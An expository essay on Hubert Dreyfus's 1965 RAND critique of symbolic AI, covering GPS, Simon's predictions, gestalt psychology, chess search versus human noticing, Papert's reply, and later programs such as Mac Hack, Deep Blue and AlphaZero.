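# Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of early artificial intelligence: gestalt perception, the body and the reply from AI researchers

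## Symbolic AI in 1965 and the RAND paper

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued for most of his career that digital computers, programmed as they were in the 1950s and 1960s, could not match ordinary human intelligence. He first made the case at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a ninety-page paper from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. He claimed that people notice, understand and recognise things without working through a series of explicit steps, and that a machine limited to such steps will get stuck where people do not. Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001) calls the paper the first detailed critique of artificial intelligence (AI) to appear in print. Many AI researchers were hostile to it, and Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long technical reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus extended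 the argument in 1967 and again in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Readers who know the later work tend to read it back into the 1965 paper. For instance, his well-known argument that intelligence requires a body appears there only in a footnote, where he declines to defend it.

### What a symbolic program did

Dreyfus attacked what is now called symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligent behaviour by having a computer manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The symbols are arbitrary. As Brey points out, the word "dog" neither looks like a dog nor has any built-in connection to one. The rules are formal, so they depend only on a symbol's shape, not its meaning. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who did their early work at RAND, showed in the late 1950s that a computer could do more than arithmetic by manipulating symbols in this way. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*,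 Dreyfus (1992) fully credits them with showing that a string of bits could stand for any feature of the world and that a program could serve as the rules relating one feature to another.

Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, shows how this worked. Suppose the task is to turn the logical expression (P∨P)∨Q into Q∨P, where ∨ means "or". The program compares the two strings and finds an extra P. It searches its list for a rule that removes repetitions, finds "A∨A becomes A", and applies it to get P∨Q. The letters now match but are in the wrong order, so it looks for a rule that changes order, finds "A∨B becomes B∨A", and gets Q∨P. The strings now match, and the program stops. It follows the same steps whether P stands for "it is raining" or for nothing. Newell and Simon used harder puzzles, with twelve rules, but the procedure was the same. The program finds a difference between the current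 expression and the goal, then finds a rule that reduces it. They called this means-ends analysis.

Usually several rules apply at once, and the program has to try them, so the possibilities multiply with each step. In a game where every position allows three moves, there are 3 possible positions after one move, 9 after two, 59,049 after ten and about 3.5 billion after twenty. A machine that examines a thousand positions a second needs about a minute to examine the positions ten moves ahead, and about forty days for those twenty moves ahead. This exponential growth is much faster in chess, where a typical position allows about thirty moves. Looking ahead three moves by each side means considering some 729 million sequences.

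The standard remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb that narrows a search but may discard the best answer. If a heuristic discards the least promising of the three moves each time, the twenty-move search shrinks to about a million positions and takes seventeen minutes. But the number still doubles with every further move, so the heuristic only delays the problem. The program would also discard a winning line that began with a move that looked bad, such as giving up a queen. Dreyfus held that every heuristic then in use either excluded some possibly good moves or left the search open to exponential growth.

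### Programs as theories of thinking

To test whether GPS solved problems the way people do, Newell and Simon gave a person a logic problem, asked him to think aloud while solving it, and wrote down what he said in a record called the protocol. They then ran the program on the same problem and had it print each step, producing a machine trace. They compared the two line by line to see whether the person and the program used the same rules in the same order. To the extent that they did, Newell and Simon took the program to be a theory of how the person had been thinking. In one comparison that Dreyfus examines closely, they reported that GPS explained everything their subject did, "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness".

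The program's traces also contained a good deal of searching that the subject never mentioned. Newell and Simon supposed that he had done it silently or without being aware of it. This is a reasonable working guess, since nobody reports everything he thinks, but it makes the theory hard to refute because a step missing from the protocol no longer counts against the program. Dreyfus adds that the method works only on tasks people can describe as they do them. Thinking aloud is much harder when recognising a face than when solving a logic puzzle.

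All this matters only to someone who wants the program to think as people do. Dreyfus called research with that aim cognitive simulation. Its researchers tried to copy the steps of human thought as well as its results, while others cared only about the results. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, was good enough to beat a former Connecticut champion but was not designed to imitate a human player. Brey counts Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, among the researchers who did not claim to reproduce human thought processes, but considers the difference between the two camps less important than what they shared.

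Dreyfus distinguished cognitive simulation from artificial intelligence because they are open to different objections. Evidence that people do not search through lists of alternatives would refute cognitive simulation, but a computer might still reach the same results by a different method. He thought both camps nevertheless relied on what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking can be analysed into simple, determinate, separate operations. He argued that nothing else could explain why anyone would expect to find a step-by-step method for everything people do. This argument is a little hasty, since a researcher might expect further success simply because earlier programs had succeeded. Dreyfus in effect concedes this later in the paper, where he writes that only experiment can determine how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics will go.

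### Simon's four predictions

Expectations in the field were very high, and Dreyfus opened his paper with the most famous statement of them. In a talk of November 1957 Simon announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". He went on to predict that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
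2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most psychological theories would be written as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of what such programs are like.

Simon and Newell published the text in the journal *Operations Research* early in 1958, so The New York Review of Books later credited the announcement to both men and dated it to that year. Some later accounts also leave out the prediction about music. The prediction about psychology is the least quoted of the four, but it is the one cognitive simulation was meant to fulfil, so Dreyfus's argument about human thinking applies to it most directly.

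The ten years ended in November 1967 without a computer becoming chess champion or proving an important new theorem. When Dreyfus wrote, two years remained, and he granted that it was too early for a definitive test, but he could compare the predictions with progress so far. Simon was no less ambitious in 1965, when, according to Brey, he predicted that by 1985 computers would be able to do anything a human being could.

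### Phenomenology and gestalt psychology

Dreyfus came to these claims through phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that starts from a careful description of lived experience, before any theory about what causes it. Edmund Husserl founded it in Germany at the start of the twentieth century. He opposed philosophers who treated the laws of logic as facts about how human minds happen to work and, more broadly, objected to mistaking the scientific picture of the world for a description of experience. Martin Heidegger in Germany and Maurice Merleau-Ponty in France then applied the method to practical activity and to perception. Few people at Harvard cared about phenomenology in the 1950s. According to First Things' *A Life of Being-in-the-World*, Dreyfus read Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty there with fellow graduate students and dined regularly with Aron Gurwitsch, who had studied with Husserl.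 Fellowships then took him to Freiburg, Louvain and Paris. He met Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Jean-Paul Sartre during this period and, according to the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam* (2017), found the conversations disappointing but the books worth the effort.

In 1992, Dreyfus wrote that his criticism of AI from 1965 on grew out of his study of Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The 1965 paper only partly supports this. It refers to Wittgenstein throughout its discussion of language and recognition, but Merleau-Ponty appears in only one footnote, and the bibliography of forty-three items does not include Heidegger. Most of the phenomenology in the paper comes from Gurwitsch.

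Gestalt psychology plays a larger role. Max Wertheimer, Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka founded the school in Germany in the years after 1910, in opposition to psychologists who explained perception and thought as elementary sensations and ideas linked by association. The gestaltists held that organised wholes in perception and thought are not built up from independently given parts. The usual example is a melody, which listeners hear as the same tune when it is played in another key, even though every note may change. Wertheimer later applied the idea to problem solving in *Productive Thinking* (1945), which Dreyfus used heavily. Dreyfus probably met gestalt psychology through the phenomenologists, since both Gurwitsch and Merleau-Ponty drew on it extensively.

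Dreyfus placed the computer in an existing quarrel between gestaltists and associationists. AI, he wrote, had made associationism "operational and given it a second wind". In a footnote he put the gestaltist position in programmers' terms, saying that thinking involves global processes that nobody can understand as a sequence of discrete steps, or even as a set of such steps running in parallel. If the gestaltists were right, doing many simple operations at once would not help. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, their collaborator on the early programs, had claimed to combine the best of both schools. Dreyfus answered that they either wished to obscure the issue or had misunderstood both schools.

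### How the paper came about

Dreyfus began teaching philosophy at MIT in 1960. Some of his students, who also studied under Minsky, told him that his course was out of date because AI researchers were about to solve the problems of understanding and perception he was teaching. Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I.* (1985) traces his quarrel with the field to those remarks. He asked his younger brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, about this claim. Brey writes that this connection led RAND to hire Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's work.

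Accounts disagree about when Dreyfus began working with RAND and when he wrote the paper, but evidence in the paper resolves most of the disagreement. Some writers say RAND hired him for the summer of 1965. But a note on the opening page traces the paper to an informal talk he gave at RAND in August 1964, so the connection must be at least a year older. Brey dates the writing of the paper to 1964. A first version may well date from then, but the printed text is later, because it cites a September 1964 article and a 1965 book, and in it Dreyfus describes the chess championship that Simon predicted as two years away.

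Paul Armer, who had brought Dreyfus to RAND, expected an impartial review and received an attack on the foundations of the field. He held the paper back for a while, then decided that an unwelcome conclusion did not justify withholding it. Armer had a small stake in the matter, since he had suggested that intelligence forms a continuum along which machines could advance, and Dreyfus's closing pages partly argue against that idea. Brey reports that Newell and Simon objected too. RAND finally issued the paper in December 1965 as P-3244, with a disclaimer that the views were the author's alone and that RAND reproduced such papers as a courtesy to members of its staff. Simon later resented seeing the RAND name on it. RAND had also published much of what Dreyfus was criticising, and six items in his bibliography are RAND papers or memoranda by Newell, Simon or Shaw.

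### The plan of the paper

In Part I Dreyfus reviews the state of four fields: game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. In Part II, which takes up more than half the paper, he looks for a common source of their difficulties. He finds it in human abilities that let people avoid the difficulties altogether, and pairs one ability with each field.

| Field | How programs worked | What people do, according to Dreyfus |
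|---|---|---|
| Game playing | Search guided by heuristics | Fringe consciousness: marginal awareness of things not attended to, which still affects how the attended object looks |
| Problem solving | Trial and error | Insight, or essence/accident discrimination: grasping which features of a problem are essential |
| Language translation | Listing every possible reading | Ambiguity tolerance: making a meaning only as exact as the situation requires |
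| Pattern recognition | Checking lists of traits | Perspicuous grouping: recognising something by its likeness to a typical case |

Pairing each ability with one field simplifies Dreyfus's argument, because the abilities depend on one another. He derives perspicuous grouping from the other three, and he says that ambiguity tolerance presupposes fringe consciousness and insight. He discusses pattern recognition last because he thinks progress in the other fields depends on it.

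In the rest of Part II, Dreyfus attacks the associationist assumption. By the end he believes he has removed the only good reason for optimism, but he admits at the start of Part III that nothing so far sets a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human performance. So in Part III he turns from the processing to the information processed, and argues that some of the information people use in everyday life cannot be put into the explicit form a digital computer needs. The claim that there is a boundary in principle rests on Part III, because Parts I and II could be right in every detail about the programs of 1965 and still leave open what better ones might do.

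### Why alchemy?

The paper's title comes from an analogy in its last few pages. Alchemists, Dreyfus writes, had an early success when they distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt. This encouraged them to spend several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold, and despite repeated failures they never accepted that it could not be done by chemical means. He saw the same sequence in AI, where a dramatic early result on an easy task was followed by diminishing returns and then more optimism. Researchers quickly produced a mechanical dictionary but did not go on to achieve good translation. Programs soon played legal chess but then hardly improved. The sequence does not hold everywhere, since Dreyfus says that pattern recognition had no simple early successes.

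Dreyfus objected partly to how researchers measured progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. (The Harvard Department of Philosophy traces the joke to Stuart, who told it about a monkey.) Feigenbaum and Feldman had also written that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus reprinted the passage with the philosopher's stone in place of human intelligence, and the same reasoning then supported the search for the stone.

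In comparing AI to alchemy, Dreyfus argued that researchers were working at the wrong level, not that thinking machines were impossible. He pointed out that physicists did eventually turn lead into gold, once they had stopped working as alchemists and had reached the level of the atomic nucleus. He thought discrete information processing was the wrong level for AI, and for the long run he recommended research on machines of an entirely different kind, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

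The analogy with alchemy has a weak point. Chemistry and then nuclear physics explained why the alchemists' methods had to fail, but in 1965 nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence. Eight years of slow progress after 1957 could have meant either a dead end or a difficult period. Dreyfus partly concedes this, writing that researchers who preferred some concrete results to none "cannot be refuted" and that anyone who insists on a proof of impossibility will be hard to dislodge. He asks them to look at the promises and the results instead.

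## Chess: noticing a threat versus searching for moves

Simon's prediction about a chess champion was the easiest of his four to check. Dreyfus also used chess for his most concrete argument that people do something other than search.

### The record in 1965

In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote the first of the programs Dreyfus reviewed. It played on a reduced board, six squares by six, and examined every possible sequence of two moves by each side. It beat a weak player, which led Newell, Shaw and Simon to write that "we have at least entered the arena of human play". A year later Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 computer played on the full board. Examining every sequence was no longer practical, so the program considered only seven plausible moves at each turn. Two moves by each side then led to 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions, instead of the 810,000 that thirty legal moves a turn would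 produce. Newell, Shaw and Simon credited Bernstein's program with two "passable amateur games".

Their own program followed in 1958. They described it as good in the opening but not yet fully debugged. In October 1960, in what Dreyfus calls its last official bout, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. He found no improvement after that. Burton Bloom at MIT had made the latest attempt, and his program too played "a stupid game". In nine years, Dreyfus wrote, the only advance seemed to be from playing badly on a small board to playing badly on a full-sized one. (He also accused Simon of keeping quiet about these failures, which Papert denied.)

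By Dreyfus's own count, the Newell, Shaw and Simon program played only five or six games. Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that programs with so few games played were almost certainly full of bugs, and a loss caused by a bug is little evidence of what computers can do. Dreyfus's bibliography also leaves out the program that Alan Kotok had written at MIT in the early 1960s. That program would hardly have changed his mind, since a later version lost a match against a Moscow program 3–1 in 1966–67, according to Bill Wall's *MacHack Attack* (2008).

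### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus's main evidence about human players came from Simon, who had quoted a chess player's protocol. The player says he notices that an opposing Rook is undefended and that there must be a way to exploit this. He then works out that if he pushes a certain pawn and the Bishop retreats, he can give check with his Queen and capture the Rook.

Dreyfus points out that the player reports no search that led him to the Rook. At the start of the protocol he simply notices it, and then he begins to calculate. Dreyfus calls the first step zeroing in and the second counting out. Counting out means going through explicit alternatives one by one, and everyone agrees that chess players do this. Zeroing in is often vaguer than spotting an undefended piece, as when a player feels that his opponent "looks weak over here".

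Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the Rook by a search he did not mention. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions in choosing a move. With about thirty legal moves and thirty replies to each, looking one move ahead for each side already produces 900. The player also needs some of his hundred positions for the analysis that comes after he has found the Rook. Dreyfus therefore calls it "impossible" that the player examined the opponent's pieces and their possible defenders until he came across the right one.

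This step doesn't work. In the estimate, considering a position means imagining a move and looking at the result. To find an undefended Rook, a player only has to inspect the current board. The opponent has at most sixteen pieces, and checking whether each has a defender doesn't use up any of the hundred positions. The estimate is also based on what players report, so it puts no limit on what they do without reporting it. Papert points out that a chess program has to examine every piece on the board, if only to decide which legal moves are plausible. By 1972 Dreyfus had dropped "Impossible!" and wrote that such a check would use up too many considerations, which has the same problem.

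A weaker claim is still sound. Much of the selection takes place before the player reports any analysis, so a theory that explains only the analysis does not explain how he came to analyse that part of the board.

### The fringe of consciousness

To explain how a player's attention gets to the right place, Dreyfus starts with what the psychologist William James called the "fringes of consciousness". Someone in a room with a ticking clock may notice the ticking only when it stops, so he must have been marginally aware of it before. Someone searching a crowd for a friend is vaguely aware of many faces he never examines. Dreyfus thinks neither example quite fits chess, because in neither does the person make positive use of what is on the fringe.

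Dreyfus found a better model in the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that things in the background of our attention affect how the thing we focus on looks. In Dreyfus's example, the front of a house looks thicker than a facade to someone who knows the house, because he is marginally aware of the rooms behind it. His knowledge of the rooms is part of how the front looks to him, rather than something he infers after looking. Dreyfus argues that cues from all over the chessboard similarly make one area look promising or dangerous, without the player attending to any of them separately.

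He then poses a dilemma for anyone who says that the player was counting out unconsciously. If the unconscious search is fast and accurate, why does it stop at the Rook instead of continuing until the best move comes to mind, which would spare the player the slow, awkward work of conscious calculation? If it is inadequate, what does he gain by switching to a conscious version of the same process? Dreyfus adds that nobody in cognitive simulation had tried to explain how even a successful unconscious search would turn into the experience of an area looking interesting.

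The dilemma holds only if both stages do the same job, and they need not. A quick, rough process may be good at suggesting candidates but bad at verifying them, while a slow, exact one may be the reverse. Chess programs already divided the work this way. A routine called a plausible-move generator chose which legal moves to consider, and a search then worked out their consequences. In a footnote, Papert likens the generator to zeroing in and the search to counting out, though he warns against taking the analogy too literally.

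Dreyfus could answer that a generator scores moves one at a time, whereas the player takes in the board as a whole. But his evidence is how noticing feels, and Papert objects that the feeling is a poor guide to the mechanism. A clear blue sky looks continuous, he says, although the retina detects it with separate receptors. By 1972 Dreyfus conceded that the dilemma was not a proof and claimed only that it put the burden of proof on the other side.

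Dreyfus's notion of the fringe describes well what noticing is like, but it does not explain why the cues on this board make the Rook stand out and leave a harmless pawn in the background. Simon's group later tried to explain this.

### Is checkers different in kind?

Samuel's checkers program played well and the chess programs played badly. Dreyfus thought this was because checkers has fewer lines of play to search. Checkers has only two kinds of move, captures are compulsory, and pieces block each other, so a program can examine every line of play "to a depth of as many as twenty moves", Dreyfus wrote, which he thought was enough for a good game. In chess the tree grows too fast for this, so a program has to prune it and a person has to zero in.

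Huston Smith, an MIT colleague who admired Dreyfus's work, repeated the claim in a typescript he gave to Papert. In Smith's version, it is possible to explore all possibilities "to a depth of twenty moves or ...". Papert replied that any of his freshmen could have shown Smith why this was absurd.

Papert gives 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. His calculation uses 5, the number he thinks a student who did not know checkers would guess. With 5 choices at each move, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of twenty moves. A computer that took a microsecond to examine each sequence would need three years to choose one move. With 7 choices, there are about 80,000 trillion sequences, and the same computer would need about 2,500 years.

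Papert adds that even three legal moves per position would rule out the search. At a microsecond per alternative, that search would take only about an hour, but no chess program of the 1960s came near that speed. Dreyfus later reported that a strong program of 1967 once spent fifteen minutes on 26,000 alternatives, or about thirty a second. At that rate, the same search would take nearly four years.

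These sums assume that the program examines every sequence, but programmers already knew a way to avoid this, now called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has established that move A leads at worst to an even position. It then finds that the opponent's first reply to move B wins the Queen. It can drop B without looking at the other replies, because B is already worse than A. Pruning of this kind never changes the value the search arrives at, because it skips only work that could not have affected the result.

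The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. In the ideal case, it always examines the best move first, and the number of final positions it has to examine falls from *b*ᵈ to 2*b*^(d/2) − 1, where *b* is the number of legal moves in each position and *d* is the search depth in moves, assumed to be even.

| | Checkers (7 legal moves) | Chess (30 legal moves) |
|---|---|---|
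| Final positions 20 moves deep, no pruning | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| The same with ideal alpha-beta pruning | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Depth within a billion final positions, no pruning | 10 moves | 6 moves |
| The same with ideal alpha-beta pruning | 20 moves | 11 moves |

Ideal pruning reduces the twenty-move checkers search to about 565 million positions. Papert's imaginary computer would finish that search in under ten minutes, but a machine examining thirty positions a second would need more than seven months. No program could prune ideally, because one that could always identify which move to examine first would not need to search. Dreyfus's claim was wrong for any machine of his day, with or without pruning.

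The calculation also weakens his contrast between chess and checkers. Ideal pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in either game. A perfectly pruned chess tree grows by a factor of about 5.5 per move (the square root of 30), which is slower than an unpruned checkers tree. Chess is much harder, but only by degree, and a faster machine or a better ordering of moves narrows the difference. Dreyfus's complaint about heuristics still holds, since alpha-beta pruning discards no good moves but leaves exponential growth, but he underestimated how much a program could gain from slower growth.

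On a more charitable reading, "as many as twenty" may refer to the longest lines that Samuel's program searched, since Dreyfus says its search depth varied with the position. Papert considers a similar reading and replies that chess programs also follow a few long forced sequences, so the contrast between checkers and chess disappears. In 1972 Dreyfus changed "all possibilities" to "all plausible moves". This corrects the arithmetic, but a program that looks only at plausible moves is pruning its search, and in 1965 he had said that checkers did not require pruning.

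He was right about the relative size of the two games. In 2007, after a computation begun in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, but nobody has done the same for chess.

### Judging a position

A search has to stop somewhere, and the program must then judge the position it has reached, which Dreyfus expected to cause trouble too. Whether a piece is in danger, for example, depends on whether an enemy piece attacks it, what defends it, whether the capture would expose a check or allow a forced mate, who is ahead, and the stage of the game. Some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a crude definition of danger would lead to crude play, while a sufficiently refined one would put the program in a loop. Human players avoid this problem because they define "danger"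 only as precisely as the current move requires.

Papert answered that a definition may refer to itself without being circular. Programmers define the factorial of a number as that number times the factorial of the number below it, and add that the factorial of zero is one. Each step refers to a smaller number until it reaches zero. A chess program can treat danger in much the same way by playing out the captures on the board. Every capture removes a piece, so the process must end. The program can also stop early and accept a rough estimate, which looks a lot like the adjustable precision that Dreyfus said only people had. Dreyfus had also admitted that he did not know how complete a definition good chess would need.

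### Dreyfus plays Mac Hack

Richard Greenblatt, an MIT undergraduate, saw the moves of one of the games between the Kotok program and its Moscow rival in late 1966. Within a month he had a working program of his own, usually known as Mac Hack. Greenblatt could adjust how selective its plausible-move generator was at each level of the search. Papert explains that including every legal move on the first few levels let the program avoid the simple traps that catch a novice.

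It was not strong at first. In a tournament in January 1967, it scored half a point from five games and received a provisional rating of 1239, according to a report reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2017). The reporter called it a beginner that could produce "a couple of pretty combinations" but was very weak in the endgame. It then improved quickly. According to ChessBase, in 1967 it beat a player rated 1500 and won the prize for Class D, a category for weaker club players. Its best results were a draw against a player rated 1880 and a win against one rated 1720.

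Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack VI in 1967. In an interview quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, Greenblatt remembered that Gerald Sussman had brought Dreyfus over and suggested a friendly game, though Greenblatt said in 1992 that he had not been there himself. The record of the game in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)* shows that Dreyfus played White, in a common opening called the Giuoco Piano, and lost in 37 moves.

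Papert wrote that the machine trounced Dreyfus. Simon, in a remark that the wiki takes from another website, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, calls even this too generous and judges him "simply a beginner". Beating him was therefore no great feat, and Mac Hack's tournament results are much better evidence of its ability.

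The newsletter of SIGART, a professional group for AI researchers, reprinted the game. Its only comment was a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the newsletter had misquoted him, since he had been stating a fact rather than making a prediction. The full sentence supports him, because it begins with "Still" and ends by noting that the world championship Simon had promised was only two years away, so it describes the programs of 1965. Dreyfus had also reported only that one program lost to a ten-year-old, but *MacHack Attack* later said he had claimed that no program could beat one. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, gives a similar account.

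But Papert had a better point than the newsletter did. Dreyfus had used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that progress had stalled and that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. The question is then whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not a world champion and did not think like a person, he was denying only that machines would be superhuman, and few researchers had claimed that much. If he said yes, his way of locating the limit had failed within two years. I see no way for the 1965 argument to escape this problem, because Dreyfus never said how good a chess program would have to be to refute him.

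Dreyfus changed his argument in 1972. He granted that Mac Hack's fifteen-minute search through 26,000 alternatives had produced an excellent move, but pointed out that a human player considers only 100 or perhaps 200. If people find better moves with so much less searching, they must rely heavily on something other than search. This argument does not depend on programs playing badly, and it is the strongest form of his point about the Rook.

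### How Simon explained noticing

Simon agreed that the question needed an answer. In 1969 he and Michael Barenfeld published a program that simulated where a player looks during the first few seconds of studying a position. It started at one piece, identified which pieces attacked or defended it, and moved to one of those, without searching for moves. Simon and Barenfeld compared its path with the eye movements that two Soviet psychologists, Tikhomirov and Poznyanskaya, had recorded from an expert player, who made about twenty fixations in five seconds. The program and the expert both kept returning to the most important pieces. Such a process would quickly detect an undefended Rook by looking for its defenders and finding none. The evidence is slight, since many other explanations could fit a match with one expert's eye movements, but it shows that a program could pick out important pieces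 without a tree of moves.

William Chase and Simon studied the role of experience in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. With middle-game positions from real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished and all three placed only a few. The master had therefore done better because he remembered arrangements of the kind that occur in chess, not because he had a better memory in general.

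In a second task the players copied a position that stayed in view, and Chase and Simon recorded when a player glanced back at it. The pieces a player placed after a single glance tended to be related, for instance because one defended another or they formed a familiar pawn structure. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. They proposed that a master has stored tens of thousands of them, and that recognising one brings a plausible move to mind. On this account the player notices the Rook because he has seen similar arrangements many times.

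This supports a good deal of Dreyfus's argument, because it means that masters see the board in organised groups and that much of their skill comes before any counting out. Simon still disagreed about how the groups arise. Dreyfus thought the whole position shapes how each part looks, while Simon thought a player recognises small stored patterns and assembles them. The experiment does not settle this. It had three participants, and the chunks usually held only a few pieces, which leaves open how a master judges an entire position as won or lost.

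Later studies of masters under time pressure suggest that they can play well largely by recognition, but that time to search still prevents mistakes. Fernand Gobet and Simon (1996) found that Garry Kasparov's performance fell by only about 100 rating points when he played several strong opponents at once and so had far less time for each move. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003), however, found that grandmasters made more and larger blunders in fast games than in slow ones.

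### What later programs did

Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in theory calculate chess out completely, because it is a finite game. In practice, he expected heuristic programs to remain poor, and he thought the best use of a computer was to count out alternatives for a human who had already zeroed in. He wrote that such a player would be "a formidable opponent". A 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and computers supported this guess, as two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters.

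Dreyfus was wrong about programs on their own. In 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, IBM's Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or some 36 billion in three minutes, and judged them by criteria that its programmers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. *Mindless Machines*, an essay from the 1980s by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, had declared that "No program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts". Deep Blue won by combining such rules with a search no expert could perform. Its victory did not answer the question Hubert Dreyfus had raised in 1972, because nobody supposed that Kasparov was looking at billions of positions.

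AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, bears more directly on that question. David Silver and colleagues (2018) gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. Its neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical connections, takes in a position, estimates who will win, and assigns a probability to each move. The search then concentrates on the moves with the highest probabilities. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions and kept the fast search.

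AlphaZero's learned sense of where to look made up for a thousandfold difference in searching. This supports Dreyfus's view that good play depends on more than counting out, and his doubt that programmers could supply the rest by writing down masters' rules. But AlphaZero runs on digital hardware, and Dreyfus had said that significant progress in games like chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine.

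A program can play very strong chess without searching during the game. Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024), also at DeepMind, trained a network on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the available moves, about 15 billion scores in all. The network estimates the value of each legal move in the present position and picks the highest, without playing out any replies. Against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was much lower, about 2300. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish had used search to produce the scores.

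Such a network may do some looking ahead internally, rather than simply seeing the right move. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its outer search switched off. They chose positions with one clearly best line of play and tried to read the later moves of that line from the network's internal activity. A simple decoder identified the program's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, with 92 percent accuracy. When they disturbed the activity associated with the squares of those later moves, the network got worse at choosing its first move.

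Leela's design bears on Dreyfus's dilemma about the unconscious search. Its network looks some way ahead in a single fast pass, but it cannot continue to the end because the pass has a fixed number of steps. An explicit search can continue for as long as there is time, and Leela plays better with one than without. A player could therefore have a fast process that stops at the Rook and still gain by calculating from there. This doesn't establish whether people work this way, but each stage can be useful even when both involve looking ahead.

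## Problem solving: insight versus trial and error

A chess player has to find the part of the board that deserves attention. Someone solving a logic or geometry problem has to decide which of its features matter, and may not know what to search for until then. Dreyfus called this ability insight, a term he took from Wertheimer. He argued that Newell and Simon's programs lacked it and worked only because the programmers had supplied the insight in advance.

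### From the Logic Theorist to GPS

The Logic Theorist, which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote before GPS, looked for proofs in elementary logic. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems they tested it on from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from each theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that led to it in one step. If something was missing, the program tried to prove that next. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that people had found problem solving "mysterious" because nobody had understood what sequences of simple processes could do. They thought such programs removed the mystery.

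The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without any heuristics. In effect, his method supposes that a formula is false and looks for a contradiction. For example, (P∨P)→P, where → means "implies", is false only if P∨P is true and P is false. But if P∨P is true, so is P. This is a contradiction, so the formula is a theorem. Every step removes a logical symbol, so the method always finishes. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, because each "or" can split the argument in two and twenty of them can produce about a million cases, but the theorems in *Principia* are too short for this to matter.

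Dreyfus thought it significant that the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem proving, Wang's program, used no heuristics. This has little bearing on Simon's theory of human thinking, since nobody supposed that students worked like Wang's program. It also supports Dreyfus's argument less than he implies, because a theorem-proving program that finds every proof by a fixed routine does not need the insight he considered indispensable.

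The Logic Theorist's heuristics came largely from its designers' introspection. For GPS they relied instead on the protocols of college students, as they explain in a paper printed in Computers and Automation (1959). In means-ends analysis, the problem solver looks for a means of reducing the difference between what he has and what he wants, and if that means is unavailable, obtaining it becomes a new goal. Their example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which his car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so he looks for a telephone to tell the shop he needs one.

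In logic, GPS used a ranked list of differences and a table showing which rules affected each one. Suppose it has to turn P→Q into Q∨−P, where the minus sign means "not". The expressions differ in their connective (→ instead of ∨) and in the order of their letters. The connective ranks higher, so the program deals with it first. The table gives rule 6, which turns A→B into −A∨B, and the program gets −P∨Q. Only the order is now wrong, so the program applies rule 1, which swaps the two sides, and gets Q∨−P.

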